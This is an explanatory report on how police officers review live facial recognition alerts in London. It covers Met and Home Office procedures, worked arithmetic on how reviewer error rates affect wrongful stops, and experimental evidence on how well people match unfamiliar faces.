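# Human verification of live facial recognition alerts and the police decision to stop someone

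## From alert to police stop: the steps and the people

Live facial recognition (LFR) is a policing method in which cameras film people passing through a public place and software compares each face, within moments, with photographs of people the police want to find. If a face is similar enough to one of the photographs, the software sends officers an alert. Someone then has to judge whether the passer-by is the person in the photograph, and someone has to decide whether to approach them. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), which covers nearly all of London, has used LFR since 2016 and has run it as a regular operation since January 2020. The force emphasises the human role when it explains the method to the public. Its press notice *Arrest landmark for Met officers using Live Facial Recognition* says that an officer reviews each match and that an alert does not automatically lead to an arrest.

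Police use similar software in two other ways. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator takes an image from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell after a crime and searches it against stored custody photographs. According to the UK government's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025), the software returns a list of the most similar faces and a trained operator goes through it. In officer-initiated recognition, an officer photographs a person with a mobile device and runs the search on the spot. The *Live facial recognition* guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, separates this mobile search from LFR because a human has chosen which image to search. In LFR, the software picks a face out of the crowd, and human judgement comes afterwards.

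### Watchlist, camera and score

The Met's present rules date from 11 September 2024. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on a challenge to those rules, goes through them in order and is a good guide to the sequence.

The process starts with the watchlist, the set of face images that officers load for one deployment, which usually lasts a few hours at one place. Who may go on the list depends on the purpose of the deployment. At a crime hotspot, it may include people suspected of the kinds of offence common in that area, people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders. A deployment to find missing people uses a list of missing people. An alert may therefore concern a man wanted for rape, or a man who is free to walk down the street as long as he keeps away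 from children. In the Metropolitan Police's table of deployments, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the watchlists range from about 14,900 to 18,800 faces.

Cameras film everyone who crosses the "Zone of Recognition", the area where they can capture faces clearly enough to use. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, called a biometric template, and compares it with the templates on the watchlist to produce a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold the force set in advance, the software produces an alert that the face may match a watchlist image, but the police have not yet identified the person.

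The Met kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for about two weeks that July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July 2024. A score of 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that the two faces belong to one person. With a higher threshold, the system raises fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

When no score clears the threshold, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face in the footage that staff watch. A human reviewer therefore cannot catch a wanted person whom the software missed. She reviews only pairs of faces that the software scored as similar, and some of those pairs look alike to people too. Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants in the High Court case, set off an alert near London Bridge in February 2024 because he resembled a man on the watchlist, who turned out to be his brother.

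Alerts are infrequent. On 14 May 2026, a busy day by the Met's standards, the system in Brixton, south London, scanned an estimated 39,729 faces and generated 25 alerts in seven hours and twenty minutes, about one every 18 minutes. Four hours of filming at Leytonstone on 5 August produced none.

### The review

The LFR operator and LFR engagement officers share the next step. The operator watches the feed at the control point, makes sure the system is working properly and supports colleagues when an alert comes in. Engagement officers deal with the people the software flags. In operator review, a person at the control point compares the live face with the watchlist photograph and accepts or rejects the alert. Official documents use a broader term, adjudication, for the whole human assessment. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* covers immigration enforcement but describes its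 terms as in line with those of police forces. It defines adjudication as the engagement officer's assessment, with the operator's support as needed. The Met's policy assigns the task in the same way, so engagement officers have to be able to see both images, on a screen at the control point or on a handset in the street.

The decision rests with the engagement officer for a legal reason. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) explains in a footnote that an operator should not make a decision which an engagement officer merely carries out. The engagement officer must decide personally and understand the legal basis for whatever follows. The officer may decline to approach someone even if the operator favours it.

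Neither the judges' account of adjudication nor the Home Office's steps for operators and engagement officers includes a time limit for reviewing an alert. In practice, time is short because the flagged person keeps walking. At about 1.4 metres a second, they get 14 metres further into the crowd during a ten-second review and more than 40 metres during a half-minute one. Officers standing further along the pavement can make up some of that time. During the review, a Met officer must also consider whether a mistaken alert might have been caused by the subject (a hat, say, or a face that has aged since the watchlist photograph), the system, or the surroundings, such as poor light.

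Under paragraph 7.6 of the Met's policy, an alert must not lead automatically to an approach. But subject to adjudication and an assessment of risk, "the general expectation is that LFR Engagement Officers will engage with the Alerted person". The Home Office's rule is stricter, at least on paper, because its engagement officers must always be satisfied that there is a match before they approach anyone. A Met officer has to judge only whether the match is "viable", so the Met reviewer's role is closer to vetoing an alert than to establishing identity. Holgate and Farbey record that four of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025 led to no engagement, but not whether a reviewer rejected those four or officers lost sight of the person.

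A reviewer can make two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, the reviewer mistakes a stranger for the person on the watchlist and confirms the alert, and an officer may stop the stranger. In a false rejection, the reviewer dismisses a correct alert, and the person on the watchlist walks on. A false acceptance usually comes to light soon after the stop, because the stranger can show who he is. A false rejection may never come to light, because nobody stops the person or checks. Counts of reviewers' errors based on street encounters will therefore miss most false rejections.

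### The approach and what follows

An engagement is an officer's approach to the flagged person, and it can range from a question to a detention. Neighbourhood officers stand near the LFR team at each deployment to talk to the people flagged and to make arrests. Officers then check the person's identity using documents, fingerprints or a database query. Thompson showed the officers a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they ended the encounter after checking the Police National Computer's information on his brother. In April 2025, officers in Stratford, east London, stopped a man who produced a false passport, and they identified him from earlier custody photographs.

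Once officers know the person's name, they still need grounds for an arrest, search or detention. Under paragraph 7.8 of the Met's policy, they should not treat an alert alone as sufficient, and should make enough further enquiries to satisfy themselves that they have grounds. The policy makes an exception when a person does not comply and an officer honestly believes he must use his powers before he can check; he must then check as soon as he reasonably can. In one example of the usual process given by the Metropolitan Police, cameras near Denmark Hill, in south London, produced an alert in January 2025 for a 73-year-old registered sex offender. Officers stopped him and found him with a six-year-old girl, and further checks confirmed that a court order barred him from being alone with a child under 14. They arrested him on the basis of the order and the child's presence.

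The Met sorts the outcomes into arrest, "other" and no action. The force counted all 25 alerts in Brixton as true. Of these, 15 ended in arrest, two in some other outcome and eight in no action. Some of the eight were presumably people on the watchlist because of court conditions, who were complying with them.

Under the Home Office's procedures, the operator logs an assessment of every alert, the decision whether to engage, and the result, which the engagement officer reports back. The Met also requires logs of each deployment. Three levels of command supervise a deployment. A Gold commander is in charge of strategy and must ensure that the use of LFR stays necessary and proportionate, a Silver commander runs the deployment and may suspend or end it at any time, and one or more Bronze commanders have specific operational duties. In the judges' account, no commander has the job of checking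 individual face matches, and the operator and the engagement officer make that judgement.

### Fixed cameras and longer chains

The Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from a van. According to the force's *Self assessment tool*, a form on compliance with the surveillance camera code of practice, a deployment could use up to six high-definition cameras and a single control centre inside the van. The reviewer sat a short walk from the person the system had flagged.

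From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police tried a different setup in Croydon, south London. It mounted cameras on street furniture such as lampposts at the north and south ends of the high street, and staff monitored the feeds remotely. The force switched the cameras on only when officers were on the ground. In *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, it reports 24 operations and 173 arrests. More than 470,000 people walked past, and the force counted one false alert, after which officers spoke briefly to the person and let them go. That count reflects the combined effect of the software, the threshold and the reviewers, so it can't show how much each contributed.

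The Metropolitan Police say the fixed system operates in the same way as the van, but the human check differs in at least one respect. Staff at a distant screen cannot look out of the door at the person who has just walked by, so they have only the images and whatever officers on the pavement report. The force did not explain in its announcement how remote staff and officers in the street divide the adjudication between them. That division will matter more as the method spreads. The Met has kept the Croydon cameras in use, and in June 2026 it planned to put fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of the year, as Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026) reported.

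The Home Office uses a longer process at UK ports, where it looks for people under deportation orders and people wanted for immigration-related offences. The police operate the equipment, and a police officer compares the images first. If the police officer accepts the match, an immigration officer compares the images again. If the immigration officer agrees, they send a description of the person to a second immigration officer, who approaches the person and establishes their identity, nationality and immigration status. The second comparison is another chance to catch a mistake. But the officer who approaches the passenger relies on a colleague's description, which is hard to reconcile with the Home Office rule that the engagement officer must make a personal decision. It is unclear which of the two immigration officers that rule refers to.

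### What the human check is for

Police and officials expect people to do three jobs between the alert and the stop. A reviewer should catch the software's mistakes before they affect a member of the public. An officer, rather than the software, should make the legal decision, because powers to stop, search and arrest belong to officers who have grounds to use them. Someone should also be answerable afterwards, which is the purpose of the logs and the chain of command.

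One of these jobs can be done without the others. An officer who glances at two faces and approves the match has made a decision and left a record in the log, but may have caught no errors. An operator may reliably reject mistaken alerts while the officers on the street act on the ones she confirms without judging the match themselves.

The evidence on whether people do these jobs comes in several kinds. Arithmetic shows how many mistaken alerts should get past a reviewer, given the error rates of the software and the reviewer and the number of watchlisted people who walk by. Psychologists have measured how well people match unfamiliar faces, and whether a machine's answer sways them, in experiments where the researchers know the right answer but participants don't have to decide before someone walks away. Academic observers watched officers handle real alerts at a small number of deployments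 during the London trials of 2018 and 2019. Reports of wrongful stops and arrests show how a check fails, though not how often. Police statistics supply rates, but these depend on how a force decides which alerts to call false. Statutes, policies and court rulings establish who must decide and on what grounds, while evidence of whether officers in the street decide that way comes from the observers and the case reports.

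## How a human reviewer changes the error rate: the arithmetic

A reviewer can only remove alerts, and she will remove some correct ones along with the false ones. The share of stops that reach the right person therefore depends on the share of alerts that were correct before her review and on how much more likely she is to accept a correct alert than a false one.

In an invented deployment, 100,000 people walk past the cameras and 25 of them are on the watchlist. The software raises an alert on 80 per cent of the 25, which makes 20 correct alerts. It also raises an alert on 8 in every 10,000 of the other people. Even this low rate produces 80 false alerts, because there are about 4,000 other passers-by for every person on the watchlist. Only 20 of the 100 alerts are correct.

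Suppose that the reviewer accepts 90 per cent of the correct alerts and 30 per cent of the false ones, which is 18 of the 20 and 24 of the 80. If officers stop everyone she passes, they make 42 stops, and 18 of them, or 43 per cent, are of the right person, compared with 20 per cent without her review. She prevents 56 mistaken stops but also rejects the alerts for two sought people, and more than half of the people stopped are still the wrong ones.

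### The formula

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before review there is one correct alert for every four false ones, so the odds that an alert is correct are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The reviewer is three times as likely to accept a correct alert as a false one (90 divided by 30). Multiplying 0.25 by 3 gives 0.75, or three correct stops for every four wrong ones, which is the same as 18 to 24. In general:

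odds that an accepted alert is correct = odds before review × (share of correct alerts accepted ÷ share of false alerts accepted)

If C is the number of correct alerts, F the number of false ones, h the share of correct alerts the reviewer accepts and k the share of false alerts she accepts, then

hC / kF = (C / F) × (h / k)

and the share of stops that are correct is hC / (hC + kF). This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and statisticians call h / k the likelihood ratio. A reviewer who accepts everything has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds where they were. So does one who tosses a coin, except that the coin also lets half of the sought people go.

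A reviewer can improve her ratio most by lowering k. Accepting every correct alert would raise the invented reviewer's ratio only from 3 to 3.3. Cutting her acceptance of false alerts from 30 to 10 per cent would raise it to 9, and 69 per cent of the stops would be correct.

Real reviewers can do about as badly as the invented one. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, gave 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had scored as similar. The volunteers accepted 67 per cent of the true pairs and 21 per cent of the false pairs that came closest to passing the strictest threshold in the study. The ratio between these rates is 3.2. In the invented deployment, 44 per cent of stops would then be correct, and a third of the sought people would not be stopped. The researchers had picked unusually hard pairs of both kinds,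 so these rates are probably worse than the average for all pairs, although the photographs were much better than a street camera's.

### When nearly every alert is correct

If the same invented reviewer receives 1,000 alerts, of which 990 are correct, she accepts 891 of the correct alerts and 3 of the 10 false ones. The share of stops that are correct rises from 99 per cent to 99.7 per cent. Her review prevents 7 wrong stops, but police also miss 99 people they were looking for.

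The operator was right on 898 of the 1,000 alerts, but she would have been right on 990 if she had approved every alert without looking. A force that judged its operators by how often they were right would be rewarding them for not reviewing. The Met's published counts, in which nearly all alerts are true, are much closer to this case than to the one with 80 false alerts in 100.

With these acceptance rates, review prevents one wrong stop for every sought person it causes police to miss when 87.5 per cent of alerts are correct. Above that share, the missed people outnumber the prevented wrong stops. These counts don't settle whether review is worth having, because the two harms differ in kind. Missing a man wanted for rape is serious, but missing one who is on the watchlist only because of court conditions, and is complying with them, may do no harm. A wrong stop can be a short conversation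 or a long, public one, and it happens to someone the police had no reason to look for. On the invented figures, a force that keeps the reviewer is treating one wrong stop as at least as bad as 14 missed people, unless it can get her to reject fewer correct alerts.

It might do that by asking her to reject only pairs that plainly show different people. If she then accepted 99.5 per cent of correct alerts and half of the false ones, she would prevent 5 wrong stops and miss about 5 sought people. This reasoning gives some support to the Met's "viable" test.

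The formula treats h and k as fixed, but people's answers change with the mix of matches and mismatches they see. In the ID-checking experiments of *You shall not pass*, participants made more errors on the rarer kind of pair, both when 20 per cent of pairs were matches and when 20 per cent were mismatches. Earlier studies disagree about whether people become worse at telling faces apart when mismatches are rare. But several found that people lean towards "match" when matches are common, according to Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. Suppose the invented reviewer leans further towards "match", until she accepts 98 per cent of correct alerts and 70 per cent of false ones. Her total mistakes on the 1,000 alerts fall from 102 to about 27, but she now accepts 7 of the 10 false alerts, up from 3.

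### A second reviewer

One remedy is to require two people to agree, as the Home Office does at ports and as some laws demand. Suppose that, in the earlier deployment with 20 correct alerts in 100, a second reviewer has the same acceptance rates as the first and officers stop only the people both reviewers accept. If the two judge independently, 81 per cent of the correct alerts pass both reviews (90 per cent of 90 per cent), as do 9 per cent of the false ones (30 per cent of 30 per cent). The likelihood ratio becomes 9, and 69 per cent of stops are correct.

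Two reviewers are independent here if the first's acceptance of a false alert makes the second no more likely to accept it, and the first's rejection of a correct alert makes the second no more likely to reject it. If the second reviewer copies the first, the second review changes nothing. Real pairs probably fall between these two cases. The table, in which all the figures are invented, includes a case where, of the alerts the first reviewer has accepted, the second accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Fractions in the table are averages over many such deployments.

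| Rule for stopping someone | Correct stops | Wrong stops | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One reviewer accepts | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Both accept, judging independently | 16.2 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Both accept, with partly shared errors | 17.1 | 14.4 | 54% |
| Both accept, the second copying the first | 18 | 24 | 43% |
| Either accepts, judging independently | 19.8 | 40.8 | 33% |

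The last row matters where an engagement officer can stop someone based on her own reading of the images after the operator has rejected the alert. If her review can only add stops, the public is worse off than with a single reviewer.

Experiments with pairs of people suggest that adding a second judge usually improves accuracy less than it would if the two people's errors were independent. Dowsett and colleagues found that people matched faces better when they worked in pairs. But Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, note that in those experiments the better member's accuracy limited the pair's, or the pair did worse than independent errors would predict.

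The gap in skill between the two judges also matters. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, collected ratings of 84 pairs of faces from 73 people, including professional face examiners and students, and from a neural network trained to recognise faces. They averaged the ratings of every possible pair of judges and compared each result with the better judge's own score. The benefit of averaging shrank as the gap in accuracy widened. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a person could be 0.092 less accurate than the machine and still improve on its result when their ratings were averaged. Most people who were further behind made the combined result worse than the machine's alone.

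Averaging two ratings lets a confident judge outweigh a doubtful one, but police give the reviewer a veto. She can reject a match however high the software's score, and if she lets a doubtful match through, the record of the decision will not show her doubt unless someone writes it down. She also knows that the software has already chosen the pair of images she is reviewing.

### Why people and software make the same mistakes

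The software is in effect the first reviewer, so the question of independence applies to it too. On the busy day in Brixton, the system compared nearly 600 million pairs of faces, even assuming the Met used its shortest watchlist of that year. Alerts come from the pairs that the software scores as most similar, so a false alert is quite likely to show two people who really do look alike.

People also judge by likeness. *Understanding face matching* reports an experiment in which viewers were more likely to mistake two people for the same person the more alike the two looked. Shaun Thompson's brother was a good match for him by both the software's standard and a human viewer's.

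Evidence from the Australian passport office suggests that the software's selection of faces makes the human task harder. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, used commercial software to search more than a million passport photographs for the eight most similar to each applicant, then asked students whether the applicant was among them. With adult faces, the students were wrong on more than half of the trials, compared with 30 per cent in an earlier experiment where researchers had built line-ups of ten faces by hand. Some of the difference comes from ageing, since the passport photographs of one adult were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing cannot explain the mistakes the students made when the applicant was not in the list, which White and colleagues attribute to the look-alikes that software can find in a very large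 database. The two experiments used different photographs, so comparing them does not show how large this effect is.

Edakoth and colleagues measured the effect more directly. They sorted false matches by the strictest threshold each would pass, and their volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false pairs in the loosest band and 21 per cent in the strictest. A reviewer's k therefore depends partly on the software's settings. It also depends on which program is used. People accepted false matches from some of the four programs nearly twice as often as those from others, although the programs were about equally accurate.

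A strict threshold still leaves fewer false matches after human review than a loose one. For every million comparisons between different people, the loosest band contains 900 false matches and the strictest 9. At the volunteers' error rates, about 77 false matches would survive review in the loosest band and 2 in the strictest. Raising the threshold removes far more mistakes than the reviewer's poorer performance adds, though the reviewer then accounts for less of the reduction in mistakes.

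The reviewer also never sees a face that scored below the LFR threshold, so she can't correct missed matches, the errors that people are best at correcting. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) point out in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that software often misses a true match because of a mask, an injury or a poor image, which a person may easily see past. They suspect that people's ability to correct these misses is the main reason earlier studies found that people and machines work well together.

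Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, compared how 177 people and ten neural networks judged the pairs in a test for forensic examiners. On pairs showing different people, the networks tended to rate two faces as slightly less alike when people rated them as more alike (a correlation of −0.19). If this held for live alerts, human review would be a better safeguard than the argument so far suggests. But the test had only seven such pairs and, unlike the pairs in live alerts, they were not selected by the software.

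Tests on larger sets of face pairs suggest a moderate overlap between the pairs that are difficult for people and those that are difficult for software. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems and found that they and people tended to have trouble with the same pairs, with a correlation of 0.41 for pairs showing one person and 0.27 for pairs showing two. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the correlations between human and machine similarity ratings were 0.54 and 0.43. The six commercial systems agreed with one another much more closely than with people, so a second program would be a less independent check than a person.

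Some of the software's mistakes should be easy for a person to catch. When Hancock and colleagues altered photographs to change each person's apparent sex, the most accurate system they tested still matched nearly all of them to other pictures of the same people. A human reviewer would probably reject such a pair at a glance, but only if she was looking for the error. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people often let a simulated system's errors stand, even on pairs that more than 89 per cent of viewers judge correctly without help.

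### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the reviewer has time to give her normal judgement. On the street she may not, and h and k may change as a result. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports experiments in which tighter time limits did not make people accept more of a simulated system's errors. At every time limit, however, people were less accurate when the system gave them a wrong answer, and on average they did worse with its help than the system did alone.

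The model also holds only if officers wait for the review. Suppose that in the invented deployment they stop half of the flagged people before the reviewer has finished. In total they then stop 19 of the 20 sought people and 52 of the 80 others, and the share of correct stops falls from 43 per cent to 27 per cent. A careful reviewer cannot make up for this, because her decisions affect only half of the alerts.

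Finally, officers check the identity of the person they have stopped, which can be a much stronger test than another look at the photographs. Fingerprints do not depend on whether two faces look alike, so errors in checking them are largely unrelated to the errors that produced the alert. If a check confirmed 99 per cent of the right people and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, nearly 99 per cent of the people it confirmed would be the right ones, even though most of the stops were mistaken. A force could therefore make hardly any mistaken arrests even if most of the people it stopped were not on the watchlist. But the check comes too late to spare those people the stop, and it cannot identify anyone on the watchlist whom the reviewer let go.

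## Experiments on how well ordinary people and officials match unfamiliar faces

Psychologists use a matching task to measure how often people accept two faces as the same person, both when they are and when they are not. They show someone two photographs of faces side by side and ask whether they belong to the same person. Both photographs stay in view, so the task does not test memory. In most versions half of the pairs match, so guessing gives a score of about 50 per cent.

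One standard test is the Glasgow Face Matching Test. Its short form has 40 pairs of full-face photographs, and the photographs of the same person were taken minutes apart with different cameras. These conditions are much better than a street camera offers, yet the 194 people in the norm group averaged only 81.3 per cent correct. Individual scores ranged from 53 to 100 per cent (Lander, Bruce and Bindemann, 2018, *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*). Averages were lower with harder photographs, at 66 to 68 per cent in the three experiments of *Individual differences in the detection, matching and memory of faces*.

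*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017) suggests that people underestimate how difficult it is to match unfamiliar faces because they judge their skill with strangers by their success with faces they know. In an experiment in *Two Factors in Face Recognition*, participants were right 87 per cent of the time with familiar faces and 60 per cent with unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows a face has seen it tired, laughing, badly lit and years younger, and can allow for those differences. Someone looking at a stranger may have only one photograph, and can't tell whether a difference between two images means that one person has changed or that there are two people.

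An officer who has arrested a man several times is therefore well placed to spot a false match between him and someone else. With more than 14,000 faces on a watchlist, reviewers will seldom know the person that well.

### Passport officers and live applicants

In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers on an ordinary working day at the Sydney Passport Office. Thirty-four students posed as applicants and went from desk to desk, handing each officer a numbered card. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one. The students could not see the screen, so their manner could not give away the answer. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student.

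The officers accepted 14 per cent of the wrong photographs and rejected 6 per cent of the right ones. Suppose a reviewer with these error rates receives 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. She would send officers to about 19 people the police were looking for and 11 others, so 63 per cent of the stops would be of the right person. A real LFR reviewer would probably do worse, because the Sydney test was easier. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each look-alike from 17 students of the same sex. LFR software compares each passer-by with thousands of faces, so its false matches probably look more alike.

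Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to the position of an engagement officer, who may be comparing the person in front of her with a watchlist photograph on a handset. Seeing someone in person does not seem to help. White and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found people no better at matching a live person to a photograph than at matching two photographs.

The researchers had no control group at the desks. Two years later they asked 27 officers and 38 students to judge 84 pairs of photographs that matched new pictures of the volunteers with older ones. The officers took much longer than the students and did better in only one of the four conditions. Together, the two groups accepted 71 per cent of the true pairs and 11 per cent of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is about 6.7, the same as at the desks, but a reviewer who accepted pairs at these rates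 would reject 29 in every 100 correct alerts, compared with 6 at the rates recorded at the desks.

Thirty officers also took the Glasgow test and scored 79.2 per cent, slightly below the norm, though the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy did not rise with years in the job in any of the three tests, although some officers had more than twenty years' experience. Nearly all had completed a short course on comparing faces. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right.

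### When software picks the look-alikes

The comparison between officials and untrained people gave the same result when software chose the faces. In the second experiment of their 2015 study, White and colleagues gave eight-face lists from the passport database to 24 passport staff, who checked an average of about 60 such lists a day at work, and to 48 untrained people. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that he was not there.

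The staff were right on 48.1 per cent of the lists and the untrained people on 47.6 per cent. Half of the lists did not contain the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50 per cent without catching any frauds. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1 per cent. Years of service again made no difference to accuracy among the staff or the examiners.

Of the tests on working officials, this one comes closest to what an LFR operator does. In both, software searches a large collection for faces that resemble the target, and a person then decides whether a resembling face belongs to the same person. The LFR operator's task is easier in one respect, because she judges a single pair of images and can't pick the wrong face from a row of eight. But it is also harder, because one of her images shows someone walking past a camera rather than posing for a passport photo.

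The software also differs, because the Australian system returned eight faces for every applicant, however poor the resemblance, whereas an LFR threshold screens out the weaker resemblances. The passport database was over fifty times the size of a Met watchlist, but the Met's cameras search the watchlist tens of thousands of times in a day, and it isn't clear which process produces closer look-alikes. The error rate of one in two is therefore a poor guide to how often LFR operators are wrong. The study is more useful for showing that people who made these decisions every day were no better at them than people who never had.

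Children's faces were harder still to match. In the earlier experiment with students, accuracy was 45.1 per cent for adult applicants and 39 per cent for children, although the children's photographs were taken closer together (about six years apart on average). A force that used LFR to look for missing children would need to take this lower accuracy into account.

Newer experiments resemble police work more closely. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, reproduced the screen on which Italian police search custody photographs. They showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds, then a list of 50 candidates, and let them call up the original face to compare. When the right person was not on the list, people who saw the candidates in a grid wrongly picked someone 28 per cent of the time, compared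 with 41 per cent for those who saw four at a time in a column and 40 per cent for those who saw one at a time. The difference between the grid and one-at-a-time displays fell just short of statistical significance. Screen layout can evidently affect accuracy about as much as the choice of operator.

This was a retrospective search, and neither its participants nor the volunteers Edakoth and colleagues tested were police. No published experiment seems to have had police LFR operators judge alerts from their own cameras.

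### What makes the task harder

LFR operators work under time pressure, which has increased face-matching errors in experiments. Fysh and Bindemann gave 80 students 200 pairs of photographs, each pairing a good portrait with a small student-card photograph taken at least three months earlier. Only 15 pairs showed different people. A progress bar displayed the remaining queue, and a dial showed whether the student was keeping up with a target, which varied from an average of ten seconds per pair down to two. Students could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time later. Their error rate was 7 percentage points higher with a four-second target than with a ten-second one. In a second experiment with 60 students, the error rate was 5 points higher with a four-second target than with a six-second one, and the extra errors were mostly on pairs that showed two different people. *Matching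 Faces Against the Clock* (Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, 2016) had already reported a loss of accuracy of less than 11 points with easier photographs.

An LFR reviewer can often take more than four seconds before the flagged person is out of reach, but she may not use the extra time. Students who had eight seconds per pair of faces took about three. The reviewer also has to consider more than the face, such as why the person is on the watchlist and whether it is safe to approach. In an older experiment that Bindemann and colleagues describe, people with six seconds did worse than people with fifteen only when they also had to check details such as age, height or address.

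The students' answers in the 2017 experiments changed more over the session than under time pressure. Between the first 40 pairs and the last 40 in the first experiment, accuracy fell from 74 to 53 per cent on different-person pairs and rose from 66 to 81 per cent on same-person pairs. The students had become much readier to answer "same", though not reliably worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. If a reviewer's accuracy changed this much over a day, and she had 20 correct alerts for every 80 false ones, the share of her stops that were correct would fall from 39 to 30 per cent. In the second experiment, the drop on different-person pairs was smaller, from 63 to 54 per cent, and could have been chance. But Fysh and Bindemann cite three other studies that found the same drift, one of which gave people regular rest breaks.

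An LFR operator who sees 25 alerts in seven hours is more likely to have trouble keeping her attention on a quiet screen than to tire from comparing faces, and these experiments do not reproduce that difficulty. Tiredness probably still matters, since people who are short of sleep also do worse on different-person pairs, according to *Understanding face matching*.

Old photographs reduce matching accuracy more than time pressure does. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* summarises a 2013 experiment by Megreya and colleagues, in which people recognised 90 per cent of same-person pairs when both photographs were taken on the same day and 70 per cent when they were taken months apart. When people had to find the face among ten others, the figure fell from 79 per cent with same-day photographs to 58 per cent with those taken months apart. The paper's own experiments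 found a similar drop, from 91.2 to 76.7 per cent. White and colleagues found that when the photographs were old, their participants were much more accurate on different-person pairs than on same-person pairs. They plausibly suggest that people grow less like their old photographs over the years but no more like a particular stranger. An out-of-date custody image should therefore lead reviewers to dismiss correct alerts more often than to confirm false ones.

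The student-card experiments give a rough idea of how much poor image quality reduces accuracy, though the loss depends on how poor the image is. At the start of the session, before the drift set in, people were right on 66 per cent of same-person pairs and 74 per cent of different-person pairs, compared with an average of about 81 per cent on the Glasgow test. Some of that gap is due to the age of the card photographs.

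Covering part of the face also makes matching less accurate. Carragher and Hancock (2020), in *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance*, tested 138 people with images of masks superimposed on one face, both faces or neither. Masks had a large negative effect on accuracy, and the effect was the same size for one mask as for two. They also made people more inclined to say that two unfamiliar faces belonged to different people. In *Two face masks are better than one*, this bias was strongest when only one face was masked, as when an operator compares a masked passer-by with an unmasked custody photograph. Glasses and sunglasses also reduce accuracy, according to *Face masks and fake masks*.

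Ethnicity affects accuracy less than familiarity does, at least on average. In the experiment that compared familiar and unfamiliar faces, participants were right on 75 per cent of faces of their own race and 71 per cent of others, a gap of 4 points, compared with 27 points for familiarity. *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces* (Wang, Laming and Andrews, 2022) also found that people matched faces of their own race more accurately, and that those who did well with one group tended to do well with the other. Experience with faces of other races may narrow the gap. *Multi-cultural cities reduce disadvantages in recognizing naturalistic images of other-race faces* tested how well people learned new faces. Three groups of participants did worse with another race, but White people in Toronto and East Asian people born there did not.

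The gap can reverse when software chooses the faces. In White and colleagues' test with passport lists, participants were right on 52.3 per cent of the lists for non-white applicants and 48.1 per cent of those for white applicants. The researchers suspect that the software found closer look-alikes for white applicants because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white. If so, the racial make-up of a watchlist could affect which passers-by are hardest to tell from the people on it, whatever the reviewer's own background.

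Not every study finds that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, but the effect can be large. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly half of them when a tenth were. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested whether people who check identity cards at work resist this effect. In the first of their three experiments, 24 security professionals and 54 other people each judged 100 pairs, of which 10, 50 or 90 per cent were mismatches. Both groups made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rare, so the professionals' work did not protect them from the effect.

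### Training and feedback

Agencies usually respond to matching errors by sending staff on a course. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed eleven such courses for police, border, passport and intelligence staff. Most lasted a day or less. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison, but fewer than half mentioned that the task is difficult.

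The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside control groups who studied something unrelated to faces or took training already known not to work. Two one-hour online courses did not improve the accuracy of 60 students. Nor did a half-day course improve the accuracy of 204 staff of an Australian government agency, who had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years. Of these trainees, 93 per cent believed they had improved, compared with 31 per cent of the control group. Staff who become more confident but no more accurate may be harder to correct.

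A three-day course for a UK police service did somewhat better. Towler and colleagues tested 32 of its trainees, both officers and civilian staff, on the Glasgow test and on pairs resembling the service's casework, such as a custody photograph beside a CCTV still. The trainees improved slightly, but not consistently across tests. Of the evidence on training, this study bears most directly on police, but it concerns retrospective work, where an investigator has time to compare faces feature by feature. A reviewer with ten seconds could not use much of that method even if it worked.

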